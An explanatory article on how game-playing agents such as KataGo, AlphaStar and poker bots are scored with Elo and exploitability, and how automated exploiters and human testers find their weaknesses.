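# Testing Game-Playing AI Against Human Opponents: What People Find and What Automated Exploiters Find

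## How game-playing agents are trained and scored

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go, poker or a competitive video game. Over the past decade, several agents have become superhuman, meaning they win most of their games against the best human players under stated rules. This standard is based on average results, so a superhuman agent may still lose consistently to some opponents. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays well above the level of human champions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat that opponent.

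Human testers can look for weaknesses of this kind by playing the finished agent until they find something that works. Alternatively, researchers can train an automated exploiter, a second program whose only task is to beat the agent. Agents still have these weaknesses after training because of how they learn, and developers don't notice them earlier largely because of how they score the agents.

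### Learning by self-play

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose moves. The policy assigns a probability to every legal move in each situation the agent can observe, so the agent may always make the same move in a given situation or may choose among several at random. In most current agents, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network so that the agent wins more often.

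In self-play, a program plays against current or earlier copies of itself and learns from the results, without human games to imitate. KataGo uses the same basic method as AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. KataGo's network mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. Before each move, a tree search uses both outputs to explore continuations. Go programmers count the positions it examines as "visits", and more visits mean stronger play. After the game, training shifts the move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and the estimate towards the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training targets. By the time Wang and colleagues attacked it, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000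 days on one V100 graphics processor.

Part of the appeal of training a learner against a copy of itself is that the opponent is always about the right strength. A learner that plays someone far weaker wins whatever it does, so it learns almost nothing about which of its moves were good. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) shows this mathematically for games where the odds of winning depend only on a single skill number for each player.

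### Win rates and Elo ratings

The plainest score is the win rate, the share of games an agent wins against some opponent, with a draw usually counting as half. A win rate means little until one knows who the opponent was. The rating system that Arpad Elo proposed for chess in 1961 deals with this by giving every player one number, R, and predicting results from the difference. The expected score of player A against player B is

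$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game the system corrects the rating by the size of the surprise:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

S is the actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss) and K is a constant, commonly 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player rated 400 points above their opponent gains about 3 points for winning and loses about 29 for losing.

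An Elo rating measures skill relative to a given pool of players, and *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) defines it that way. If the pool changes, an agent's rating can change even though the agent is the same. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) note in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that adding many copies of an opponent the agent beats can inflate its rating. Changing the pool can also change how strategies rank against each other. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which rock has the best average result against an evenly spread population, but scissors has the best once most of the population plays close to paper.

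### Best response and exploitability

Game theory offers a score that depends on no pool. It applies most cleanly to two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other side loses. Write v(π, σ) for the average payoff to an agent with policy π when its opponent uses policy σ. The best response to π is the σ that makes this payoff as low as possible. The value of the game, v\*, is the most that a player can guarantee against every opponent, and exploitability is how far a given policy falls short of it:

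$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi, \sigma)$$

This is the shortfall for one side of the board. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average it over both sides when the sides differ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by switching policies alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each policy in the pair guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

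Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve by hand. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0, and the equilibrium policy is to play each option a third of the time. An agent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25% departs from that policy.

| Opponent always plays | Agent wins | Agent loses | Draws | Agent's average gain per game |
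|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Paper | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixes the three options gets a weighted average of these rows, so no strategy does better against this agent than always choosing paper. This is the best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, and earns its Elo rating in a pool where every other player always plays scissors. Counting draws as half a win, it scores 62.5% and settles about 89 points above the rest. A second agent, which plays rock 25% of the time and scissors 75%, would score the same in that pool and get the same rating. But against an opponent that always plays paper, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the first agent loses an average of 0.25 a game while the second gains 0.5,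 a difference that their ratings don't reflect.

Adding the paper player to the pool makes the problem worse, because it loses every game to the scissors players and its rating falls. If the scissors players are rated 1,000 and the paper player has dropped to 600, the Elo formula gives the first agent an expected score of 94% against the paper player, when the true figure is 37.5%. The lowest-rated player has a winning strategy against the highest-rated one, much as a program that loses to amateurs had a winning strategy against KataGo.

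The same gap between average and worst case appears among more elaborate programs. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 programs that play matches of 1,000 rounds and try to predict each other. Against the whole field, Phasenbott won an average of 232 points a match and Biopic won 196. But the most damaging opponent in the field took 112 points a match from Phasenbott and only 37 from Biopic. They also trained eight new learners against each of the 43 programs. The best of the eight took 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the best existing opponent. Testing against a fixed pool, even a varied one, therefore understated how badly these programs could lose.

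Exploitability is also an imperfect measure. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent that loses to one particularly clever line of play and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though the first is obviously the better player. They therefore also ask how much training it takes to find the winning line. Exploitability is also hard to compute in large games, because an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. This is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em poker, which has roughly 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. In large games, researchers can only estimate a lower bound on exploitability by finding an opponent that beats the agent.

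### Games that go in circles

Giving each player a single rating, as Elo does, presupposes that the game is transitive. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In an intransitive game, ratings can be worthless. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the strategies beat each other in a circle and all receive the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins.

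Most real games have both a transitive part and a cyclic part. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents can be split mathematically into these two parts, and *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the games where players have observed cyclic behaviour. Cycles have also appeared in Go. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues examined two cut-down versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, alongside an older program called Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these programs and five others predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

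A circle can include a player far above the human level. KataGo beats human professionals, the trained opponent beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the trained opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, but the KataGo result counts against relying on this to rule out circles among strong players. The trained opponent is a specialist, though, that can do little except beat KataGo, and ordinary competition between strong players might never produce one.

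### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

Self-play training repeatedly finds a change that makes the agent beat its current version, then adopts that change. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out that this assumes an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. A learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous version at each step but ending where it began.

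*GARIP* (2026) tested how much cycling matters by freezing trained agents (switching off their learning) and training a new opponent against each. In games where plain self-play cycled, a modified form that steers learning by a running average made agents harder to exploit. In a game without cycling, agents trained by plain self-play were the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent beat them only 25% of the time. Cycling therefore makes agents easier to exploit, but whether it occurs depends on the game.

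A closely related problem is forgetting. Once an agent's copies stop using a strategy, training no longer rewards the agent for being able to counter it, and later updates to the network can overwrite that ability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this loss of skill against earlier versions, as does *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the "game" is a chase between drones. The standard remedy is to keep the old copies and continue playing against them. Fictitious self-play trains against an even mixture of all past policies, so the agent plays many games against opponents too weak to learn from. Prioritised fictitious self-play instead weights each old copy according to the agent's win rate against it, x. A weight of (1 − x)^p favours copies that still beat the agent, and a weight of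 x(1 − x) favours those of about equal strength.

Playing against old copies also takes up training time. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents trained only against their current selves beat agents trained against saved copies in every comparison, by 1.4 to 6.1 percentage points of win rate across two learning methods. The training budget was small, and the paper acknowledges that more varied opponents might help over a longer run. Average win rates also don't measure exploitability. Still, the results help explain why a developer tracking win rate might drop the old copies.

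Adding more past versions of an agent as opponents does little to solve the remaining problem, which is coverage. An agent learns from the situations that arise in its own games. As its policy sharpens, both sides stop making certain moves, and the positions those moves lead to drop out of the training data. Developers add random noise to the search to keep some variety, but this covers little of a large game. An opponent who steers play into neglected positions faces a network that has had little data on which to base its estimates, and earlier copies from the same training run tend to have neglected the same positions. Idealised versions of self-play have been proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues cite these proofs but report that agents trained in practice are highly exploitable. They also remark that self-play will tend to have found and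 removed the easy exploits already, which leaves those that self-play had trouble reaching.

### A test case with known answers: Nim

Nobody knows the correct move in most Go positions, so it is hard to measure how much of the game an agent has failed to learn. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) avoids this problem by using Nim, a children's game with a complete mathematical solution. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

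A player can find the winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, the winning move is one that makes every column even. On the board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns of the first four heaps (001, 011, 101, 111) are already even, so the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

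Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style learner for Nim with five, six and seven heaps. It started with only the rules. Its network was an LSTM, which reads its input in sequence, with one output for moves and one for the chance of winning. After each round of training, they computed the agent's Elo rating against all its predecessors. They also compared the network's output with the provably correct answers, which is not possible in Go.

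| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Search simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Elo rating against earlier selves | rises quickly | rises more slowly | rises, then flat after about 420 rounds |
| Positions correctly judged as won or lost | 90% | over 60% | about 50%, a coin toss |

In Nim with seven heaps, the network's preferred move was also hardly better than a random one. The agent's rating had still risen for about 400 rounds because the agent was getting better at beating its own earlier versions, which were bad at Nim too.

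Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, from an expert, which finds the best move in every position that can arise. The five-heap agent shows the difference. From the start, it put 97.9% of its probability on the correct move, taking the whole heap of nine. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it put 97.4% on removing eight counters from the last heap, when the only winning move is to remove seven. More search did not help, and after four million simulations the share of the search going to the winning move had fallen to 0.0002%.

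An opponent who goes first can reach that position in one move by taking two counters from the heap of seven. This opening loses against perfect play, but it works against this agent because the agent misses the only winning reply. When the agent moved first, it almost always took the heap of nine, so its own games would seldom have reached that position.

On seven heaps the failure began at the starting position. The network rated all moves about equally, and a search of four million simulations settled on none of the three winning ones. (The paper misstates one of the three: the correct move in the heap of nine is to remove three counters, where it lists seven.)

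The proposed explanation is parity, whether a number is odd or even. Adding or removing a single counter can change who is winning a Nim position, so someone who sees nearly all of the board may still know nothing about who is winning. In Go or chess, most of the board usually gives a fair idea of the whole. A network that learns from partial regularities therefore cannot learn to evaluate large Nim positions. Without useful guidance from the network, the search produces poor training targets, and self-play stops improving the network.

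Two control experiments support this. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a plain lookup table on the five-heap board and left the rest of the training unchanged. The table reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move roughly twice as often as the network. They then changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes parity from the game, and the original network found the optimal strategy within ten rounds. Both controls used five heaps, so the evidence that parity caused the much worse failure on seven is indirect.

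It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond Nim. Zhou and Riis found a related failure in chess, where Leela Chess Zero, an open program of the AlphaZero type, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining over a million positions. But they chose Nim because it is unusually hard for neural networks, and they say they have not shown that AlphaZero-style methods cannot master it. Their network treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although it never matters in Nim, and they leave other designs to later work. A small change to the input may make a difference. *NIM*, a demonstration page from Queen Mary University of London that draws on later work by Riis, compares two models. The one given only the current board stays near chance, while the one also given the previous position can learn a local rule for restoring the balance that the opponent's last move upset.

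## How an automated exploiter searches for a winning strategy

Zhou and Riis could check their Nim agent against a known solution. Researchers have no such solution for Go, StarCraft and most card games, so they have to test agents against an opponent, such as the automated exploiter that beat KataGo. If the exploiter wins reliably, the agent has a weakness, even if nobody can say which of its moves were wrong.

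### Treating the agent as part of the game

Researchers first freeze the agent, so that its policy stays the same however often it loses. For its opponent, a frozen agent works like one more rule of the game. The opponent moves, a reply follows with fixed probabilities, and a new situation arises. Suppose the game is in state s, the exploiter takes action a, and the agent takes action b with probability π(b | s). The probability that the next state is s′ is then

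$$P_\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where P on the right stands for the game's own rules. Summing over b removes the agent's choice from the problem, which leaves a game for one player. The exploiter doesn't need to know any of these probabilities. Under reinforcement learning it tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more.

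Such an exploiter would soon find that paper scores highest against the rock-paper-scissors agent that plays rock half the time. Training then moves its policy towards paper until it always plays paper, which is the best response.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied the same procedure to agents that control simulated robots. The contests included a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling and a game in which one humanoid tries to run past another. The agents had learned by self-play over 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The exploiter could observe the game and the agent's actions, but had no access to the agent's network. At the end of each game, it received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the agents.

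In the running game, an ordinary blocker that had also learned by self-play stopped the runner 47% of the time. The exploiter stopped it 86% of the time by lying on the ground in a contorted position, which made the runner fall over or lose its way. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the same exploiter, so the exploiter had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Odd behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

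### What a win rate proves

Once training ends, researchers freeze the exploiter too and count its wins over a new set of games. Write σ̂ for the trained exploiter. The best response does at least as well against the agent as σ̂ does, so

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) \;\geq\; v^{*} - v(\pi, \hat{\sigma})$$

In a game with the same rules for both sides, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the value v\* is 0. An exploiter that wins 75% of games and loses the rest scores 0.5 per game on average, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.5. The only uncertainty in this bound comes from the limited number of games played. With 1,000 games, a measured win rate of 86% is accurate to about two percentage points.

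When the two sides differ, as with runner and blocker, v\* is usually unknown. The 86% doesn't measure the runner's exploitability, because a perfect blocker might stop even a perfect runner most of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the agent in both roles. Let g₁ be the average gain of an exploiter that plays first and g₂ the gain of one that plays second. The agent falls short of perfect play by v\* + g₂ when it plays first and by g₁ − v\* when it plays second. The two shortfalls add up to g₁ + g₂ because v\* cancels.

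Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, use this sum as their formal measure of how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. They trained exploiters against agents for six two-player video games and found that several established training methods produced exploitable agents.

A successful exploiter proves by example that an agent can be beaten, and anyone with the agent and the exploiter can rerun the games. The proof covers only the version of the agent that lost. Gleave and colleagues trained an agent further against its exploiter, and the agent learned to resist it. They then repeated the attack on the improved agent and found a new exploiter, which won by physically getting in the way.

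When an exploiter fails, either no winning strategy exists or the search missed it. In sumo wrestling, where a player who falls over loses at once, the exploiters learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. This worked against one agent, which fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling opponent. The exploiters won only 62% and 45% of games against two other agents, less than ordinary opponents from self-play did. Judged only by the exploiters' results, those two agents would have seemed safer than they were.

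### Exact and learned best responses

In a small game, a program can compute the exact best response to an agent by working backwards from the end. At the last decision, it knows the agent's probabilities and the payoffs, so it chooses the option with the highest average payoff. It then uses that average to choose the best option at the previous decision, and repeats this back to the start of the game. For Leduc poker, a simplified game often used in research, this takes 30 microseconds. Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to learn an approximate best response to the same agent, about five million times as long. They recommend learning only where the exact method is infeasible, as in no-limit Texas hold'em, which has around 10^160 decision points.

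Their exploiter combines reinforcement learning with a tree search like AlphaZero's. The search plans the exploiter's moves by using the agent's own policy to predict its replies. In card games, it also samples the agent's hidden cards, with probabilities inferred from the agent's betting. This requires much more access than Gleave and colleagues had, because the exploiter must be able to query the agent's policy in positions that haven't come up in play.

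Timbers and colleagues tested the method on agents whose true exploitability they could calculate. The table gives the exploiters' gains summed over both seats. The hold'em games allowed four betting options. Gains in those games are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

| Game | Agent | Exact best response | Learned exploiter | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
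| Leduc poker | plays at random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | trained by reinforcement learning | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | plays at random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | trained by reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| No-limit hold'em | always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 100% |
| No-limit hold'em | plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| No-limit hold'em | always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

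Against an opponent that always calls, which is about as simple as an opponent can be, the learned exploiter won just over two-thirds of what it could have. Local best response, a shortcut designed for poker, won 99%.

A very strong player would have been a worse test. Timbers and colleagues also matched the trained Leduc agent against a program that plays almost perfectly. That program won 0.72 a hand, about 30% of what a best response would have won. Near-perfect play avoids losses against every opponent, but it isn't tailored to the mistakes of a particular one.

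The exploiter did much worse at chess. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style agent and attacked it at several stages of training. The exploiter beat the version trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not the version trained on 100,000 or any later one. Repeat runs gave similar results. The agent was not especially strong. Even with search, it could beat the Stockfish engine only up to level 5, so better ways of playing against it must have existed. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter, which started from a random network, never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

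### Exploiting an agent with only a few samples

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who all write down orders for their armies and fleets and then reveal them together. A turn can have between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders, too many for a search to list. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, built an exploiter that considers only a sample. It works on the version of the game without negotiation, and chooses its orders each turn as follows:

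1. It draws a set of candidate orders for itself from one network.
2. It draws a few sets of orders for the other six players from the frozen agent's policy.
3. It plays out the turn for every pairing of the two, and a value network estimates its chances in each resulting position.
4. It plays the candidate with the highest average.

One exploiter then plays against six copies of the agent. An equal player would score a seventh, or about 14%, and Anthony and colleagues count anything above that as a lower bound on exploitability. They wanted to find exploits that need little information, because people had beaten earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. They therefore limited their "few-shot" exploiter to one, two or four sampled sets of the agent's orders each turn. It took its candidate orders from a network that imitates human players and its value network from a separate training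 run. The strongest exploiter used the agent's own value network and took candidate orders from both the agent and the human imitator.

With four samples, the few-shot exploiter's win rate was 13 to 26 percentage points above an even share, depending on which of three training methods produced the agent. The strongest exploiter's win rate was 34 to 41 points above an even share. Anthony and colleagues give 48% as an example of its win rates.

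A failed search is weak evidence that an agent can't be exploited, as the results for one of these agents show. With a single sample, the few-shot exploiter gained 0.8 points, with a margin of error of 0.9, so the true gain could easily be zero. Against the same agent, it gained 13 points with four samples, and the strongest exploiter gained 34. The gains were still rising when the experiment stopped at four samples, so the agents may be more exploitable than any of these figures show.

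A low few-shot score also doesn't prove that an agent is good at Diplomacy. Anthony and colleagues point out that an agent could get one if its copies all played an agreed set of moves and joined forces against any player who departed from it.

### Exploiters as training partners

Developers can also use an exploiter during training to find an agent's weaknesses before anyone else does. The best-known case is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training a "league" of twelve learning programs. Three were main agents, one for each playable race, and the other nine were trained to find weaknesses.

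Three of those nine were main exploiters, which played only against the current main agents. Once a main exploiter won often enough or had trained for a set number of steps, a copy of it joined the pool of opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes how the copy stayed in the pool while the exploiter went back to its starting point to look for a new way to win. The remaining six were league exploiters, which played against the whole pool, including old versions of every program, to find weaknesses that the entire league shared. They were also reset from time to time.

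Each of the twelve programs trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised processors, so the nine exploiters used three quarters of the hardware. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 distinct players.

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters would also have done worse if the main agents still had weaknesses and there was no longer enough time to find them before the next reset. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of another StarCraft II program, notes that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agent late in training, and argues that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. TStarBot-X's own league had one main agent and eight exploiters with a different design, and those exploiters stayed competitive over 57 days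 of continued training.

That supports the less flattering explanation, but the two programs differ in too many ways to be sure. Vinyals and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on their exploiters. AlphaStar's main agents improved against opponents that had learned to follow particular human strategies and had taken no part in the league.

### Why the search fails

Suppose an agent loses only to an opponent who makes ten particular choices in a row, with five options each time. An exploiter that begins by playing at random gets all ten right with probability

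$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{9{,}765{,}625}$$

or about once in 9.8 million games. If the only reward comes at the end, nine correct choices earn exactly as much as none. Every game before the first success returns the same loss, and training has no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. This is the trouble that Timbers and colleagues suspect in chess.

The result then depends on the training budget. A million random games give the exploiter about a 10% chance of finding the sequence, and raising that to 95% would take 29 million. Someone who stops at a million will probably report that the agent has no weakness, although it loses every time to the right ten moves. Timbers and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Go, where their exploiter always found a way to win but took much longer when the agent searched more positions before each move. With a smaller budget,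 they might have concluded that the extra search removed the weakness.

The exploit is even harder to find if the exploiter can already win some games by ordinary play. Suppose it wins 40% of games that way, and that a failed attempt at the ten-move sequence always loses. An exploiter that gets each choice right with probability q completes the sequence in q^10 of its attempts, which is more than 40% only when q is above 0.91. Until then, every step towards the exploit lowers the win rate, so training moves the exploiter away from it. The exploiter has reached a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves.

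StarCraft has many traps like this. Vinyals and colleagues describe a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it does worse than before. Aircraft help only after a precise series of actions spread over thousands of steps, which random exploration will almost never produce.

More training can't help if the exploiter is unable to make one of the ten choices. In Diplomacy, the exploiter can consider only the sampled candidate orders. It also plans only one turn ahead and depends on the value network to identify a position from which a longer plan would work.

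Finally, an exploiter plays the game as the simulator implements it, which may differ from the game people play. Timbers and colleagues' Go exploiter, for example, avoided passing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, which ends the game, and the software gave the exploiter the win. Human players would have removed the dead stones before scoring and given the agent the win, but most Go software leaves those stones on the board.

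The agent still made a mistake under the rules it was playing by. Its network rated the final position as a certain win. In one game, the search found that passing was bad and lowered its estimate to 0.23, but the agent passed anyway because that move had already collected so many visits. So we can learn something about the network from the exploit, but very little about whether the agent would lose to a person.

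A simulator can also hide weaknesses. Ding and colleagues stopped their video games after 300 steps to save computing time, so their tests could not have revealed an exploit that takes longer than that to work.

### Making a rare exploit easier to find

Demonstrations give the exploiter a better starting point than random play. Suppose that imitating recorded games raises its chance of making each of the ten correct choices from 20% to 60%. It then completes the full sequence about once in 165 games, which is often enough to learn from.

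Haluška and Schmid (2024), in *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, measured how much such a start helps. ByteRL is a card-game agent from ByteDance that has beaten a player ranked in China's top ten at Hearthstone. They attacked it in *Legends of Code and Magic*, a smaller game designed for AI research, in which players first build a deck from a pool of 120 cards and then battle with it.

Researchers recorded 125,000 matches in which ByteRL played itself and trained a network to predict ByteRL's moves. This clone won 42.4% of its battles against the original. They then improved the clone by reinforcement learning against the frozen ByteRL, giving a reward only at the end of each battle, and compared it with exploiters that started from a random network. The full game creates a new card pool for every match, so they limited the number of pools to control the difficulty. The win rates are averages over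 five training runs.

| Card pools in the game | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter started from the clone | 90.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 54.2% |
| Exploiter started from a random network | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 72.0% | 53.3% | 41.8% |

With 1,024 pools, the exploiter that started from a random network finished slightly worse than the clone had been before any reinforcement learning. Starting from the clone helped less when there were few pools, partly because Haluška and Schmid stopped each run once its recent win rate passed 75%. Because of that cutoff, the results with few pools probably understate how badly ByteRL can lose.

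The 54.2% result is weaker evidence because it comes from about 500 games. That puts it just under two standard errors above an even score, before allowing for differences between training runs. ByteRL also built both sides' decks, so the exploiter could look for weaknesses only in the battle. The experiment shows that ByteRL is highly exploitable in battles drawn from a few hundred card pools. The win rates fall as the number of pools grows, and they can't be used to predict what would happen in the full game.

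An exploiter that starts as a clone of the agent inherits its habits, so it rarely tries moves that the agent neglects, which is where many weaknesses are likely to be. Imitating human games instead helps only partly. AlphaStar's exploiters started from a network that imitated human players, and training penalised them for departing from it. This helped them find human-like strategies but made it harder to find ones that no human had played.

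Another approach is reward shaping, which gives the exploiter some reward for partial progress. If it received a reward after every correct choice in the ten-move sequence, it could learn the choices one at a time. Each would take about five guesses, for a total of about 50 instead of 9.8 million. But somebody has to know what counts as progress before anyone has found the exploit.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, take the signal from the agent itself. Many agents contain a function Q that estimates how much reward each of their actions will bring. After every move that doesn't end the game, the exploiter receives

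$$r = R - \alpha\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here R is the game's normal reward, and the second term is the agent's estimate of how much its best reply in the new state s′ is worth. The discount γ is slightly below 1, and the weight α was between 0.005 and 0.1 in the experiments with simple games. The exploiter therefore gets more reward when the agent's estimate falls.

Bairamian and colleagues gave all methods the same training time, and this reward produced faster learning than the normal one in noughts and crosses and Connect 4. In an Atari boxing game, it did better than a reward given only at the end of the match but worse than a reward for every punch landed. They also trained a Connect 4 exploiter that relied entirely on its opponent's evaluation, which looked only three moves ahead. Its average score fell to about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game.

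This signal is least reliable when an exploiter most needs it. In the Go exploit, the agent predicted a certain win until the very end, so a reward based on its estimate would have discouraged the exploiter's winning strategy for almost the whole game. Bairamian and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may change which strategy is optimal, and they keep its weight low because the agent's estimates are only approximate.

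A curriculum begins with an easier version of the problem. In the toy game, the exploiter could start after nine correct choices, where one guess in five wins, then after eight, and so on back to the beginning. That again takes about 50 guesses, but it works only if somebody already knows the positions along the way. A more practical curriculum starts with a weaker opponent. The chess exploiter that beat the early agent could then have trained against slightly later versions, although it might have had to start over if each version lost for a different reason. Haluška and Schmid plan a curriculum for ByteRL that adds card pools whenever the exploiter's win rate passes a threshold.

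All of these methods train a new exploiter for each agent. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) instead describes a single poker program that adapts to each opponent. It trains against strong opponents, its own past versions and deliberately flawed players, and it uses the record of earlier hands to infer what kind of opponent it faces. In Leduc poker it won about 1.0 big blind a hand from the flawed players, while a similar program without these additions won about 0.5. It did about as well against flawed players it had not faced in training.

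A single program that can exploit many opponents could make testing much less work, because a new agent would not need a new exploiter. So far the evidence comes from two very small poker games and from opponents with simple, hand-written faults. The program also has to remain competitive against strong players, so it will usually win less against a weak opponent than an exploiter trained only against that opponent.

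## Setting up play between people and a trained agent

Before people can test a trained agent by playing it, someone has to connect it to a version of the game they can play, and decide how much of a computer's speed and exact information it may use. They also have to choose the players and how many games each one gets. These choices affect which weaknesses people can find, and how much it means if they find none.

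### Keeping up with a live game

At every step, software reads the state of the game, passes it to the model and sends the model's choice back as a command. When two programs play each other, the game can pause until both have responded. People can't play a game that keeps pausing, so the model has to respond quickly enough to keep the game running.

The time limit for each decision is tight in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. Melee runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent that acts on every frame has 16.7 milliseconds per decision. *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) tested two Melee agents against other programs in games that paused until both sides had chosen an action. In separate timing tests on recorded games, the smaller agent took an average of 5.2 milliseconds per decision and the larger took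 8.7. Both are fast enough for live play, although these times exclude running the game and communicating with it.

Diplomacy allows much more time. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built an agent called SearchBot for the version without negotiation. Most of its online games allowed 24 hours a turn, and it typically searched for about 20 minutes. In games with five-minute turns, it had to finish in about two minutes, so people played against a version of the agent that considered fewer possible orders and looked fewer turns ahead.

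A failed connection can also decide a game. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which plays an online strategy game, lost one of 23 custom games against an earlier program because its connection failed. The score alone would not distinguish that loss from one in which the agent was outplayed.

### What each side sees and does

A test has parity of observation if both sides get the same information, and parity of action if both can make the same moves. Few tests have either. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained a Melee agent that took its input from the game's memory instead of the screen. This gave it exact values for each player's position, speed and current move, which a person has to judge by eye. But the software couldn't read projectiles,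 so nobody could test how the agent coped with them. This was one reason both sides played Captain Falcon, a character who has no projectiles.

The agent had fewer moves available than its opponents. It had 54 possible actions, each combining one of nine main stick positions with one of five buttons or none. Skilled players also use precise stick angles and partial tilts. The newer agents of Janati and colleagues have 61,880 possible actions, each combining one of 85 main stick positions with one of 728 combinations of the other controls.

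Some interfaces let the agent trigger a whole sequence of inputs with a single action, while a person has to enter the same sequence button by button. The agent then never makes an input error in the sequence, so a tester can't win by forcing that kind of mistake.

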